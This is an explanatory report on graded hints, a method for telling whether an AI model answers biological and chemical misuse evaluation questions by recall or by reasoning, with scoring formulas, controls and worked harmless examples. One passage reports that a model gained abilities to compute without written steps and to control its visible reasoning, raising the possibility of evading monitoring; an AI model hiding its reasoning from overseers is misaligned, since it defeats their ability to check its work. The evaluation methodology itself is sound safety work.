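# Graded hints for separating recall from reasoning in biological and chemical misuse evaluations

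## What biological and chemical misuse tests ask, and why recall matters

Biological and chemical misuse evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone make or use a biological or chemical weapon. They are a type of dangerous-capability evaluation, a category that also covers hacking and the automation of AI research. AI developers usually run them before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card or model report. The results are hard to interpret because a model can answer correctly either by recalling the answer or by working it out, and both earn the same score. Graded hints are one method for telling the two apart. The evaluator asks the same question several times, giving more help each time, and records how much help the model needs before it answers correctly.

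An ordinary benchmark measures whether a model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. Evaluators therefore have to state what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes and which physical obstacles remain. For example, a novice with a model as an excellent virology tutor still lacks materials, a laboratory and hands-on practice.

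### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), traces the practice to the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and outside groups also run tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote a virology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. It also examined unreleased versions of GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's system card on that model.

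The results inform decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, requires protections against misuse to be in place before a model that reaches a set capability level goes to outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

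A high score is best read as a reason for caution, because scores rarely settle whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI treated an earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*, as having reached the lower of its two danger levels while saying it had no definitive evidence of this. Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative marks on three of four tests for that level, and the company again called its decision precautionary, adding that laboratory trials with people might change it. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make such weapons.

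### Forms of test

Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive to grade because a script can do it, but a model can get some questions right by guessing. With four options and one right answer, blind guessing scores 25% on average. Test-writers can make guessing less likely to succeed. In SecureBio's virology test, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true one and no false one. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer one time in sixteen with four statements, and about one time in a thousand with ten.

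In open-answer tests, the model writes a short reply instead of choosing from a list of options. An expert or another model grades the reply against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer contains. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures in this form to make them harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot follow such changes unless the developer documents them. They want developers to report how the grading worked and how much human graders agreed.

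In an agent task, the model gets a piece of work, some software tools and a time limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a biological design problem in which the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The people who provided the comparison scores had two to three hours.

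The remaining forms need people throughout. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model freely and judge how useful its help would be. In trials with human participants, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, so that researchers can estimate uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success. These trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone attempting misuse, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic skipped both red-teaming and trials for Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not go beyond its existing Mythos 5. With frequent releases, developers therefore rely heavily on automated tests, where recall is hardest to spot.

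Models sometimes decline to answer all or part of a question on safety grounds, and evaluators disagree about how to count these refusals. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, so it would report 90% beside the raw 60%. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which gives 60 out of 70, or about 86%. The choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On one 60-question test, Astra scored 63% raw and 90% adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI's threshold was 80%. Both organizations also remove much of the guesswork by running some tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safety training that produces refusals.

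### The two thresholds

Companies tie their decisions to two capability thresholds. A model reaches the known-threat threshold when it can meaningfully help people with basic training make an existing kind of weapon. It reaches the novel-threat threshold when it can supply the rare expertise needed to develop a new kind. OpenAI calls its versions High and Critical, and Anthropic calls its versions CB-1 and CB-2.

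| Level | Who gets the help | What the model must make possible | Comparison in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threat: High (OpenAI) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| Known threat: CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
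| Novel threat: Critical (OpenAI) | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | None |
| Novel threat: CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon from end to end | Recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |

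OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 match only roughly. CB-1 includes deployment, while High covers only creation, so a model that helped only with creation could count as High without having CB-1 capabilities. OpenAI also uses a 2021 baseline, so help from earlier chatbots does not raise the threshold for later ones. Anthropic's definition does not specify a baseline.

The wordings for novel threats differ more. Critical covers a model that helps someone who is already an expert, while CB-2 covers a model that can stand in for a missing expert. A model that made specialists much faster but couldn't replace one might therefore reach Critical and fall short of CB-2. A model could also reach Critical under an alternative condition about working without people, even if it produced only an existing regulated agent. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's 2025 text requires the company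 to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so this text may change.

Recall matters differently at the known-threat and novel-threat thresholds. Somebody already knows the answers to questions about known threats, and a model that recalls an obscure practical detail may be giving a novice exactly what he lacks. OpenAI thinks a main bottleneck here is tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Recall alone cannot produce a new weapon, because there is no existing solution to remember. An evaluator who mistakes recall for reasoning will therefore overrate a model against the novel-threat threshold. Dismissing recall may lead an evaluator to underrate the model against the known-threat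 threshold.

### Recall, comprehension and reasoning

Recall means reproducing an answer from the training data in the same or nearly the same form. Comprehension means answering correctly when familiar material is reworded, without having to derive anything new. Reasoning means combining facts in several steps to reach an answer that was not stored.

A score cannot separate recall, comprehension and reasoning, because all three can produce the same answer. Suppose an evaluator asks on what day of the week 1 January 2000 fell, and the model correctly answers Saturday. The model used recall if it reproduced the sentence "1 January 2000 was a Saturday" from its training data. It used comprehension if the data said only that people woke up to a Saturday on New Year's Day 2000, and it connected the two phrasings. It used reasoning if it had no weekday for that date but knew that 1 January 1999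 was a Friday, and worked out that the weekday moves on by one because a year of 365 days is 52 weeks and one day.

The definitions draw on *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers by Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), but the guide defines both memorization and reasoning more narrowly. It uses "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction of a text, which fails when the wording changes much. Reasoning, in the guide, requires a search. The system starts from an input *x*, passes through a series of states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, and halts at the first step *k* where a stopping condition *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1 is met. How it chooses each step and when it stops must both depend on what it has found so far. A calculation with a fixed list of steps, however long, does not qualify.

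That strictness matters when a model applies a memorised method to new numbers. Suppose a model has learned the standard method for working out weekdays and is given a date in the year 4127. Unless a calendar in the training data ran that far, the answer was not stored, so this is not recall. The method takes several steps, which suggests reasoning, but the steps are the same every time. Nwadike and colleagues compare this to school mathematics, where a model that has seen three problems of a type may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand may solve the next by something like muscle memory. On that view, the same question can require reasoning in one model and comprehension in another, depending on a training history that outside evaluators cannot inspect.

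It is probably better to count applying a well-practised routine as comprehension, and to reserve "reasoning" for cases where the model had to choose or adapt the method. Changing the rules of a problem might reveal which the model did, though changing only the numbers will not. If the problem invents an eight-day week, for example, only a model that can adapt its stored routine will get the right answer. A model that shows only comprehension is not necessarily harmless, since much practical troubleshooting may consist of applying a known routine to a slightly different case.

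A question that requires original reasoning can also depend on a remembered fact. In another invented question, a woman turned forty on the day the Eiffel Tower was inaugurated, and her brother, nine years younger to the day, married on his twenty-fifth birthday. In what year did he marry? The tower was inaugurated in 1889, so she was born in 1849 and he in 1858, and he married in 1883. No text contains that answer, so the model has to work it out, and doing so counts as reasoning. But it must first remember the date 1889. A model that can do every step but has the wrong date will fail, and its failure will look like an inability to reason. In another context, Nwadike and colleagues distinguish the information a system has from the computation it performs, and a single score on this question mixes the two.

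### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. If the data included the test items or near copies, the test becomes a test of memory. If the data included only many practice examples of the same type, a test meant to measure reasoning can become a test of comprehension.

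Developers respond by keeping tests private. For one of its troubleshooting tests, OpenAI had scientists write out procedures they had used themselves and alter several steps of any that came from a publication. Anthropic uses unpublished measurements from a biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics. Private tests are a good defence against remembered test items but a weaker one against remembered facts, because an unpublished question may still depend on a published detail. In a cybersecurity test in the Astra system card, for example, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw that the evaluators had given it, but succeeded with a different, publicly known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated its scores on that test.

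A test is saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between models. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests for the High level may be saturated, and is considering retiring them. A test can saturate below 100%, because faulty questions and wrong answer keys can keep even a perfect model from a full score. Near saturation, a model that remembers most of the answers scores about the same as one that can work them out, and a real gain in ability from one release to the next barely changes the score.

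So a right answer without help is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Nwadike and colleagues propose that evaluators check whether the steps in the model's written reasoning are correct and whether the answer depends on them. This may be getting harder for the newest models. In the Astra system card, the UK AI Security Institute reports that Astra can do far more than its predecessor in a single forward pass (one run through the network, with no written steps) and has more control over what its written reasoning contains. The institute did not test whether Astra uses these abilities to evade monitoring, but the abilities are a reason to want a method that needs only the answers.

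Graded hints give a model the information it needs one piece at a time. They are meant to show the evaluator whether the model lacked a fact or could not combine the facts once it had them. If the model succeeds as soon as it gets one missing fact, it presumably worked out the rest itself, but it probably did not if it fails until the hint nearly contains the answer.

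## How a series of graded hints is built and scored

To write graded hints, an evaluator starts with a question and a full written solution, and splits the solution into the facts it needs and the steps that combine them. For example, an invented question might ask for the day and local time when a plane lands in Honolulu, if it leaves Tokyo at 17:20 on a Friday and flies for 7 hours 25 minutes. The solution needs three facts: Tokyo is nine hours ahead of UTC (the standard time from which countries set their own), Honolulu is ten hours behind it, and neither city changes its clocks in summer. It also needs three steps: converting the take-off time to UTC, which gives 08:20 on Friday; adding the flight time, which gives 15:45; and subtracting ten hours to get the local landing time, 05:45 on Friday.

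The times are deliberately awkward because a flight that left at 17:00 and took seven hours might match a real timetable in the training data. Asking for both a day and a time also makes a lucky guess unlikely. The evaluator then writes four versions of the question.

| Hint level | What the evaluator adds | In the invented flight question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The question alone |
| 1 | The relevant principle | Convert local times to one standard time before adding the flight |
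| 2 | The missing facts, uncombined | Tokyo is nine hours ahead of UTC, Honolulu is ten hours behind, and neither changes its clocks |
| 3 | A nearly complete solution | The plane landed at 15:45 UTC on Friday, and Honolulu is ten hours behind UTC |

Level 2 is the hardest to write. A statement such as "Honolulu is nineteen hours behind Tokyo" does part of the calculation for the model, even though it looks like just another fact. The list of facts also has to be complete. If it omits a fact that the model lacks, the model may fail at level 2 for that reason, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that it could not combine the facts it had. It is safer to include facts that seem too obvious to mention.

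The evaluator puts each version to the model in a fresh conversation. In a single chat, the model would see its earlier attempts, and another hint would reveal that the last answer was wrong. Success at level 2 would then be partly due to having had three tries. Each version also needs several runs, because a model's output is usually partly random and it can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. With 100 questions, four levels and five runs, the test takes 2,000 conversations, which a script can handle if the answers are short.

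### Cumulative, separate and requested hints

In a cumulative series, each level contains everything in the levels below it. In a separate series, each hint stands alone, so a model might get the facts without the principle. Cumulative hints are easier to interpret because the help only increases. If the score falls from one level to the next, the cause is either chance or a hint that confuses the model. But with cumulative hints it is harder to tell which part of the help mattered. If a model fails with the principle and succeeds with the principle plus the facts, it may have needed both, or the facts might have been enough. Testing the facts alone would show which, but would require 500 more conversations in the example above.

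Evaluators also have to choose between fixing the hints in advance and giving them on request. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, combined the two in a study of 41 adults, who each answered 30 short science questions. Ten questions had no hints, ten had a fixed chain of four written by a language model, and for the other ten the language model wrote each hint after seeing the person's wrong answers. Participants could request up to four hints per question and had five attempts.

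Adapting the hints made little difference to total scores. Participants averaged 6.36 right answers out of ten without hints, 7.61 with fixed hints and 7.88 with adapted ones. After a wrong answer, though, an adapted hint led to immediate success 31% of the time, compared with 24% for a fixed one. Participants also said 18% of adapted hints gave the answer away, compared with 15% of fixed ones.

An evaluator probably shouldn't accept that trade-off, though a tutor might. Adapted hints differ from one model to the next, so two models that both succeed "at the second hint" may have had different amounts of help. If the model decides when to ask, the number of hints also depends partly on how readily it asks, so a cautious model could look less capable than a rash one. Fixed hints in a fixed order are better for comparing models, and requested hints are more useful for studying how someone would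 actually use a model.

### Controls

A hint can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the information it contains. One control replaces the hint with irrelevant text of equal length, such as a paragraph about airport architecture. If accuracy rises as much as it did with the real hint, the extra text itself must have an effect, perhaps by prompting the model to write a longer answer. If accuracy falls, long prompts distract the model, and the information in the real hint raises accuracy by more than the difference in raw scores.

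Another control uses a wrong hint. Suppose the level-2 text puts Tokyo seven hours ahead of UTC. A model that relies on the hint will calculate a landing time of 07:45. If a model still answers 05:45, it must have got the right figure from elsewhere, most likely from memory. An answer of 07:45 is harder to interpret, since models sometimes follow a wrong hint even when they could recall the right figure.

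The evaluator can also give the model the hint without the question and ask it to guess the answer. The level-3 hint for the flight would fail this check, because a reader can get the answer by subtracting ten from 15:45. The level-2 hint would pass, because it doesn't mention a flight. If a model scores well on level-2 hints alone, it is getting answers from the hints, and the evaluator should rewrite them before testing anything else.

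### Leakage, convergence and information gain

Researchers who build teaching software also worry about hints that give too much away, and they have tried to measure this automatically. *HINTEVAL* (Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that scores hints on several scales, including answer leakage and convergence. It measures leakage either by counting the words that a hint shares with the answer or by comparing their meanings, which can catch a paraphrase. Convergence is how far a hint narrows the possible answers. In one version, a language model lists candidate answers and checks how many the hint rules out.

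Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. Each bit halves a set of equally likely answers, so a hint that cuts sixteen candidates to four supplies log₂(16/4) = 2 bits.

A hint can have high convergence without containing the answer. One of the toolkit's sample questions asks which musician's album *Bad* produced five consecutive number-one singles. The hint that people call him the "King of Pop" gets the maximum convergence score of 1 and a leakage score of 0.37. The hint that he holds 39 Guinness World Records scores lower on convergence (0.64) but higher on leakage (0.53). It is hard to see how the records hint gives away Michael Jackson's name more than the nickname does, so individual leakage scores may be unreliable.

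Mozafari and colleagues found that convergence and leakage tended to rise together across two large sets of hints. This is acceptable at level 3, where the hint is supposed to contain nearly everything. Level 2 needs low leakage, but its convergence depends on the solver. The three facts about clocks leave only one possible landing time for a solver who combines them but hardly narrow the choice for one who can't, and the test relies on that difference between solvers.

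Information gain is the improvement in a solver's answers when it gets the hints. Jangra and Muresan calculate it with a language model as the solver:

gain = *R*(answer with hints) − *R*(answer without hints)

*R* is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the solver's reply. The gain is calculated either for the whole chain or for each hint alone and then averaged. *R* is a fairly crude measure, because a wordy reply that mentions the right answer among several wrong ones can get full marks.

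How much a hint helps depends on the solver as well as the hint. Jangra and Muresan wanted a solver that did not already remember most of the answers but could work them out from hints. They compared 16 models and found that the Gemma-2 models gained much more than the others from the same hints. An evaluator could use a weak model to check that the hints contain useful information, but this will not predict how much a stronger model needs them, so the evaluator has to test the stronger model too.

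These automatic scores matched people's judgments better in one of the two studies than in the other. Mozafari and colleagues found moderate rank correlations between their scores and human annotators' ratings, 0.53 for leakage and 0.61 for convergence (1 would be perfect agreement). Jangra and Muresan's simplest leakage check looked for the exact answer in the hint. When it flagged a leak, participants agreed 83% of the time, but it caught under 8% of the hints that participants said gave the answer away. It missed plurals and related words, such as "volcanic" for "volcano", and a hint that an atom was the first element in the periodic table, which for most people gives away hydrogen. A language model used as a judge caught 18% of the leaks, but about three-quarters of its flags were false alarms.

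Their information-gain scores had a slightly negative correlation with whether participants said they had learned something new. This is less worrying than the leakage results, because a hint can help someone answer without teaching them anything. An evaluator who relied on the leakage checks would miss most leaks, so a person needs to read every level-2 hint, and the control that gives the hint without the question is worth running.

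### Scoring the answers

The basic score is *p*ₖ, the share of correct answers at hint level *k*, averaged over questions and runs. The hint curve is the series *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃.

Raw increases are awkward to compare because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points. Normalised gain divides the increase by the room that was left:

*g*ₖ = (*p*ₖ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

The normalised gain is the share of initially failed questions that are answered correctly with hints, provided that the hints never turn a right answer wrong. In a study by Mozafari and colleagues, for example, thirty participants correctly answered 89 of 500 trivia questions (17.8%) without help. With hints they answered 312 of the remaining 411 (the paper gives 401, apparently by mistake), which brought the total to 80.2%. The normalised gain is therefore (0.802 − 0.178) / (1 − 0.178), or about 0.76, the same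 as 312/411.

Normalised gain becomes unstable when a model's starting score is close to 100%. A model that starts at 95% on 100 questions has five left to get right, and each one changes its gain by 0.2. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If ten of the 100 questions have faulty answer keys, even an ideal solver that starts at 50% can reach a gain of only 0.8.

Another score records the lowest level at which the model solves each question. The evaluator has to define "solves" beforehand, perhaps as at least four right answers in five runs, and decide what to do when a model succeeds at level 1 and fails at level 2. One workable rule is to record the lowest level at which the model succeeds and also succeeds at every higher level. This score shows results for individual questions, which an average hides. If nearly every model needs level 3 for one question, someone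 should check whether its level-2 hint omits a fact.

For comparing many models on many questions, a statistical model can separate the ability of the model from the difficulty of the question:

logit *P* = ability − difficulty + hint effect

*P* is the probability of a right answer, and logit *P* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). The hint effect at level 0 is zero. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance without help. A hint effect of 1 raises that to 73%, but raises a 90% chance only to 96%. The formula accounts for high probabilities having less room to rise, without dividing by the remaining room, and it can be used when models have answered different sets of questions.

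Each model needs its own effect at each hint level, because the evaluator wants to know whether the same hint helps some models more than others. The simplest version can't show this, since it gives each level one effect for all models. The effect should probably vary by question as well, because some hints will be better written than others.

### Repeated runs, pairs and uncertainty

Running 100 questions five times gives 500 answers, but not 500 independent pieces of evidence. If a model always gets the same 60 questions right, the extra runs add no information about how it would do on other questions of the same kind. UK AISI, the government institute that tested Astra, says conventional analyses often overlook that runs are grouped by question and questions by subject area, and can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do. A simple precaution is to average the runs for each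 question, then calculate the uncertainty from the spread of those averages.

A score of 68% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Running the same questions ten thousand times would barely change that margin if the model answered consistently. Adding questions would narrow it, but each new question needs its own set of hints.

Comparing levels question by question reveals more about a hint's effect than comparing total scores. Suppose a model goes from 20 right answers to 25 when it gets a hint. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated samples, the increase is 5 points with a margin of error of nearly 12, and could easily be chance. But suppose the hint changed five answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. If hints had no effect, five changes would all go in the same direction, whether better or worse, only about 6% of the time.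 If the hint instead changed fifteen answers from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, the total would still be 25, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 42% of the time. Other evaluators can't make this comparison if developers publish only the percentages.

Repeated failure on a single question is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that fails all ten of ten independent runs could still have a success rate of up to 31%, at 97.5% confidence.

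### Three invented models

Suppose three models each answer 100 harmless questions like the one about the flight, with these invented results:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Normalised gain at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 20 | 35 | 68 | 90 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 20 | 22 | 25 | 88 | 0.06 |

B and C look identical without hints and much alike when given a nearly complete solution. They differ clearly only in the middle of the curve, where the 43-point gap at level 2 is far too large to be due to chance.

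B's curve suggests that the model lacked facts but could use them once it had them. It answered a net 15 more questions correctly when given only the principle, and another 33 when given the facts. This interpretation depends on the controls. If B also scored well when given the level-2 hints without the questions, the jump would suggest leakage. If it scored 20 with irrelevant text of equal length, the information in the hints was probably responsible.

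C's score barely rose when the hints gave the principle or the facts, then jumped by 63 points when the hint left only one small step. Its level-3 score shows that C evidently understands the questions and can write an answer in the right format, so neither problem explains the earlier failures. C seems unable to combine the facts, although a level-2 hint that left out something C didn't know would produce the same pattern of scores.

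A starts far ahead but gains little from the hints. Its 62 right answers at level 0 could come from memory, reasoning or a mixture, and the hints can't show which, because a model that already has the right answer has nothing to gain from them. They are informative only about the 38 questions A failed. Given both the principle and the facts, A got a net eight more of those right. This small gain is weak evidence that A is poor at combining facts and had remembered the other 62 answers. The 38 questions are presumably harder, so A's performance on them is a poor guide to how it solved the easier ones. A also fails 26 questions even when given nearly the whole solution, perhaps because some answer keys are wrong. In a real misuse test, refusals could flatten the curve in the same way.

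To tell whether A's level-0 score reflects recall or reasoning, the evaluator would have to change the questions A got right. The evaluator could add wrong hints or introduce new rules, such as a 30-hour day.

The choice of score affects how the curves compare. On the log-odds scale, if all questions are treated as equally difficult, the level-2 hint effect is 2.14 for B, 0.36 for A and 0.29 for C. A and C are close on this scale, but A's normalised gain is more than three times C's. Both scales are valid. B's lead over C holds on both, but a conclusion that holds on only one, such as a large gap between A and C, is weak.

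### Two precedents from outside biology

Evaluators of hacking and autonomous agents had used related methods by 2024. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which a contestant proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. It broke tasks into subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag. The agent (a language model that can run commands) gets one question at a time and one chance to answer each. The questions are hints even though the series does not include the answers, because a question about a particular weakness reveals that the weakness exists.

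Zhang and colleagues report three scores. Unguided performance is success without the subtasks. Subtask-guided performance is success on the final question, which asks for the flag, after working through the others. Subtask performance is the fraction of all questions answered correctly. In one example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, so it scored 1 for subtask-guided performance and 4/5 for subtask performance.

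With a single attempt at each task, four of the eight models scored higher with guidance, three scored lower and one scored the same. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%, a difference of one task out of 40. When Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each task and counted the best, guidance never lowered the score in any of four agent set-ups and usually raised it. The single-attempt falls were therefore probably mostly noise, which is a good reason to repeat runs.

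Guided and unguided agents also differed in more than the information they received. Unguided agents had 15 rounds of action in total, while guided agents had five for each subtask. A guided agent on a task with five subtasks could take 25 rounds, but only five of them on the final question. It also kept its memory from one subtask to the next. Cybench measures partial progress well, but using it to produce a hint curve would require giving agents the same number of rounds at each level and starting them afresh each time. On the hardest task, no model carried out the attack even with guidance that pointed to the right kind, which resembles C's failure at level 2.

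Google DeepMind's 2024 method tried to measure how much help the agent receives. As *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the agent produces *N* possible continuations at each step, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable, using the model's probabilities. A human expert then goes down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received.

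Choosing one of *N* continuations supplies at most log₂ *N* bits on average, so at most four bits when *N* is 16. DeepMind's method instead counts picking the continuation in position *i* as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first, about 2.6 for the second and about 8.1 for the sixteenth. The formula comes from assigning position *i* a prior probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), and these probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. To estimate the agent's chance of finishing the task alone, the method multiplies the probabilities for all the steps, which equals 2 raised to minus the total number of bits.

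Even perfect behaviour adds one bit per step to the total. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task in which the agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, for eight submissions in all. The agent succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs, but the method counted one bit for each of the eight steps and so estimated a success rate of 1/256, or about 0.4%. When they judged success by the final answer, the method underestimated the true rate on all ten of their tasks, often severely. They also point out that adding easy steps to an easy task can bring its total up to that of a hard one, so no formula can reliably convert bits into a success rate. A total in bits is at best a record of how much help the expert gave. Hint levels have the same limitation, since needing level 2 does not correspond to any particular chance of succeeding alone.

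DeepMind also used a milestone method, which is closer to a level-3 hint. The evaluator divides a task into ordered stages, starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. Højmark and colleagues found that this worked well when they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When they counted any correct final answer, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of ten tasks, because agents had found other routes. Graded hints can also fail when a solver takes another route. For example, a solver could do the flight question entirely in Tokyo time and subtract nineteen hours at the end, and a level-3 hint in UTC would help it little. Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing hints for more than one route, or by treating a low score at level 3 as a reason to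 read the model's answers.

An agent's failure at every milestone gives only limited reassurance. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails ten times at each of a task's four milestones. They ask how many more attempts it could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it could make only ten. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

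## Reference documents as hints: closed-book and open-book tests

An evaluator can also use an existing document as a hint. In a closed-book test the model gets only the question, as at level 0. In an open-book test it also gets reference documents, such as a scientific paper or a textbook passage, or it can search for them.

Documents are harder to grade than written hints. The level-2 hint for the flight question is one sentence and contains only facts that the solution needs. An airline handbook with the same facts might run to 300 pages, most of them about baggage and catering. It might also print the arrival time of a similar flight. The evaluator can't assign such a document to a single hint level, because it can hold the principle, the facts and something close to the answer. A leakage score that counts shared words means little for a text that long, because it shares words with almost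 any answer.

Reference documents are more realistic than tailor-made hints, because someone who wanted to misuse a model might well have a published paper but would be unlikely to have such a hint. Participants in one virology task received a key paper.

### Finding, understanding and applying

To do well in an open-book test, a model has to find the relevant passage, understand it and apply it to the question. A single score mixes these skills, but an evaluator can separate them by asking the same question under several conditions.

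| What the model gets | In the invented flight question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | No document | Remember the facts and apply them |
| The correct passage | The handbook's lines on the time in Tokyo and Honolulu | Understand the passage and apply it |
| The passage among distractors | The whole handbook | Find the right lines, then understand and apply them |
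| Free search | Access to the web | Find a reliable source and the right lines in it, then understand and apply them |

Suppose a model scores 30% on questions like this without a document, 85% with the correct passage, 70% with the whole handbook and 50% with free search. Its score is 15 points lower with the handbook than with the passage, presumably because it sometimes misses the right lines, and another 20 points lower when it has to find a source itself. It fails the remaining 15% of questions even with the passage, which suggests a problem with understanding the passage or applying it. A simple reading question can help to tell which. If the model correctly reports that Tokyo is nine hours ahead of UTC but still gets the landing time wrong, it understood that line but failed to use it.

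This subtraction doesn't work if a search can find the answer itself. A model that finds the solved question on a forum may do better with free search than with the correct passage, so the evaluator should record which pages the model opens.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) used much the same design for part of its collection of more than 1,900 biology research tasks. It includes 101 questions about figures in scientific papers and 100 about tables, each in three versions. The model got an image of the figure or table, the whole paper, or neither, in which case it had to find the paper itself. The question-writers were told to make sure each question could be answered only from the figure or table, not from the surrounding text.

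Accuracy fell at each step for both figures and tables. Models read the images well, especially tables, and lost the most accuracy when they had to find the right paper and then the right place in it. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced, so the gap may be smaller now. The questions also required more reading than application, so the results are limited evidence of how well a model uses what it has read.

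Access to search is a poor substitute for access to the document. Web search and code tools helped a great deal with questions about the main text of papers, but Laurent and colleagues found that scores stayed low when the answer was in a specialised database or a supplementary file. A misuse test that offers only search may therefore underestimate what a model could do for someone who uploads the right paper.

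### Crystallography with and without a passage

*OPENXRD* (Vosoughi, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of closed-book and open-book scores in a harmless science. It covers X-ray diffraction, which scientists use to work out the arrangement of atoms in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays. The test has 217 multiple-choice questions, partly drawn from a standard textbook and checked by an expert, with three or four options each. The researchers gave 74 models the questions first without any reference text, then with a passage of about a page.

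GPT-4.5 drafted the passages. For each question, it saw the answer options but not which one was correct, and had to explain the relevant concept without revealing the answer. The researchers regenerated any passage that gave the answer away or contained technical errors. Three doctoral students with four to seven years of research experience then revised the drafts for accuracy, precision, structure and relevance. They kept the average length almost unchanged, at 569 tokens compared with 566 in the drafts, so that any difference between the two versions would come from the content.

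Vosoughi and colleagues describe this as perfect retrieval and treat the results as an upper bound on what the same model could score with a real search system. The passages remove the problem of finding a source, but the bound doesn't strictly hold. A real search could return a page that contains the answer, while these passages deliberately leave it out. The passages are also more like long hints than textbook pages, since GPT-4.5 wrote each one for a particular question and was given the answer options.

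| Model | Closed-book (%) | With GPT-4.5's draft (%) | With the revised passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 93.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.3 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.6 | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 78.3 |
| LLaMAT-2-chat | 50.7 | 21.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 23.0 | 88.9 | 88.9 |

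Models in the middle of the range usually gained. With the revised passages, LLaVA-v1.6-34B gained 11.5 points (a normalised gain of 0.35) and Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.2. On average, small models gained 8.5 points and mid-sized ones 4.4, while large ones lost 1.8. The drafts helped the small and mid-sized groups less (6.2 and 2.7 points), so the students' revisions seem to have helped. A badly written passage can therefore make a model look worse at using information than it is.

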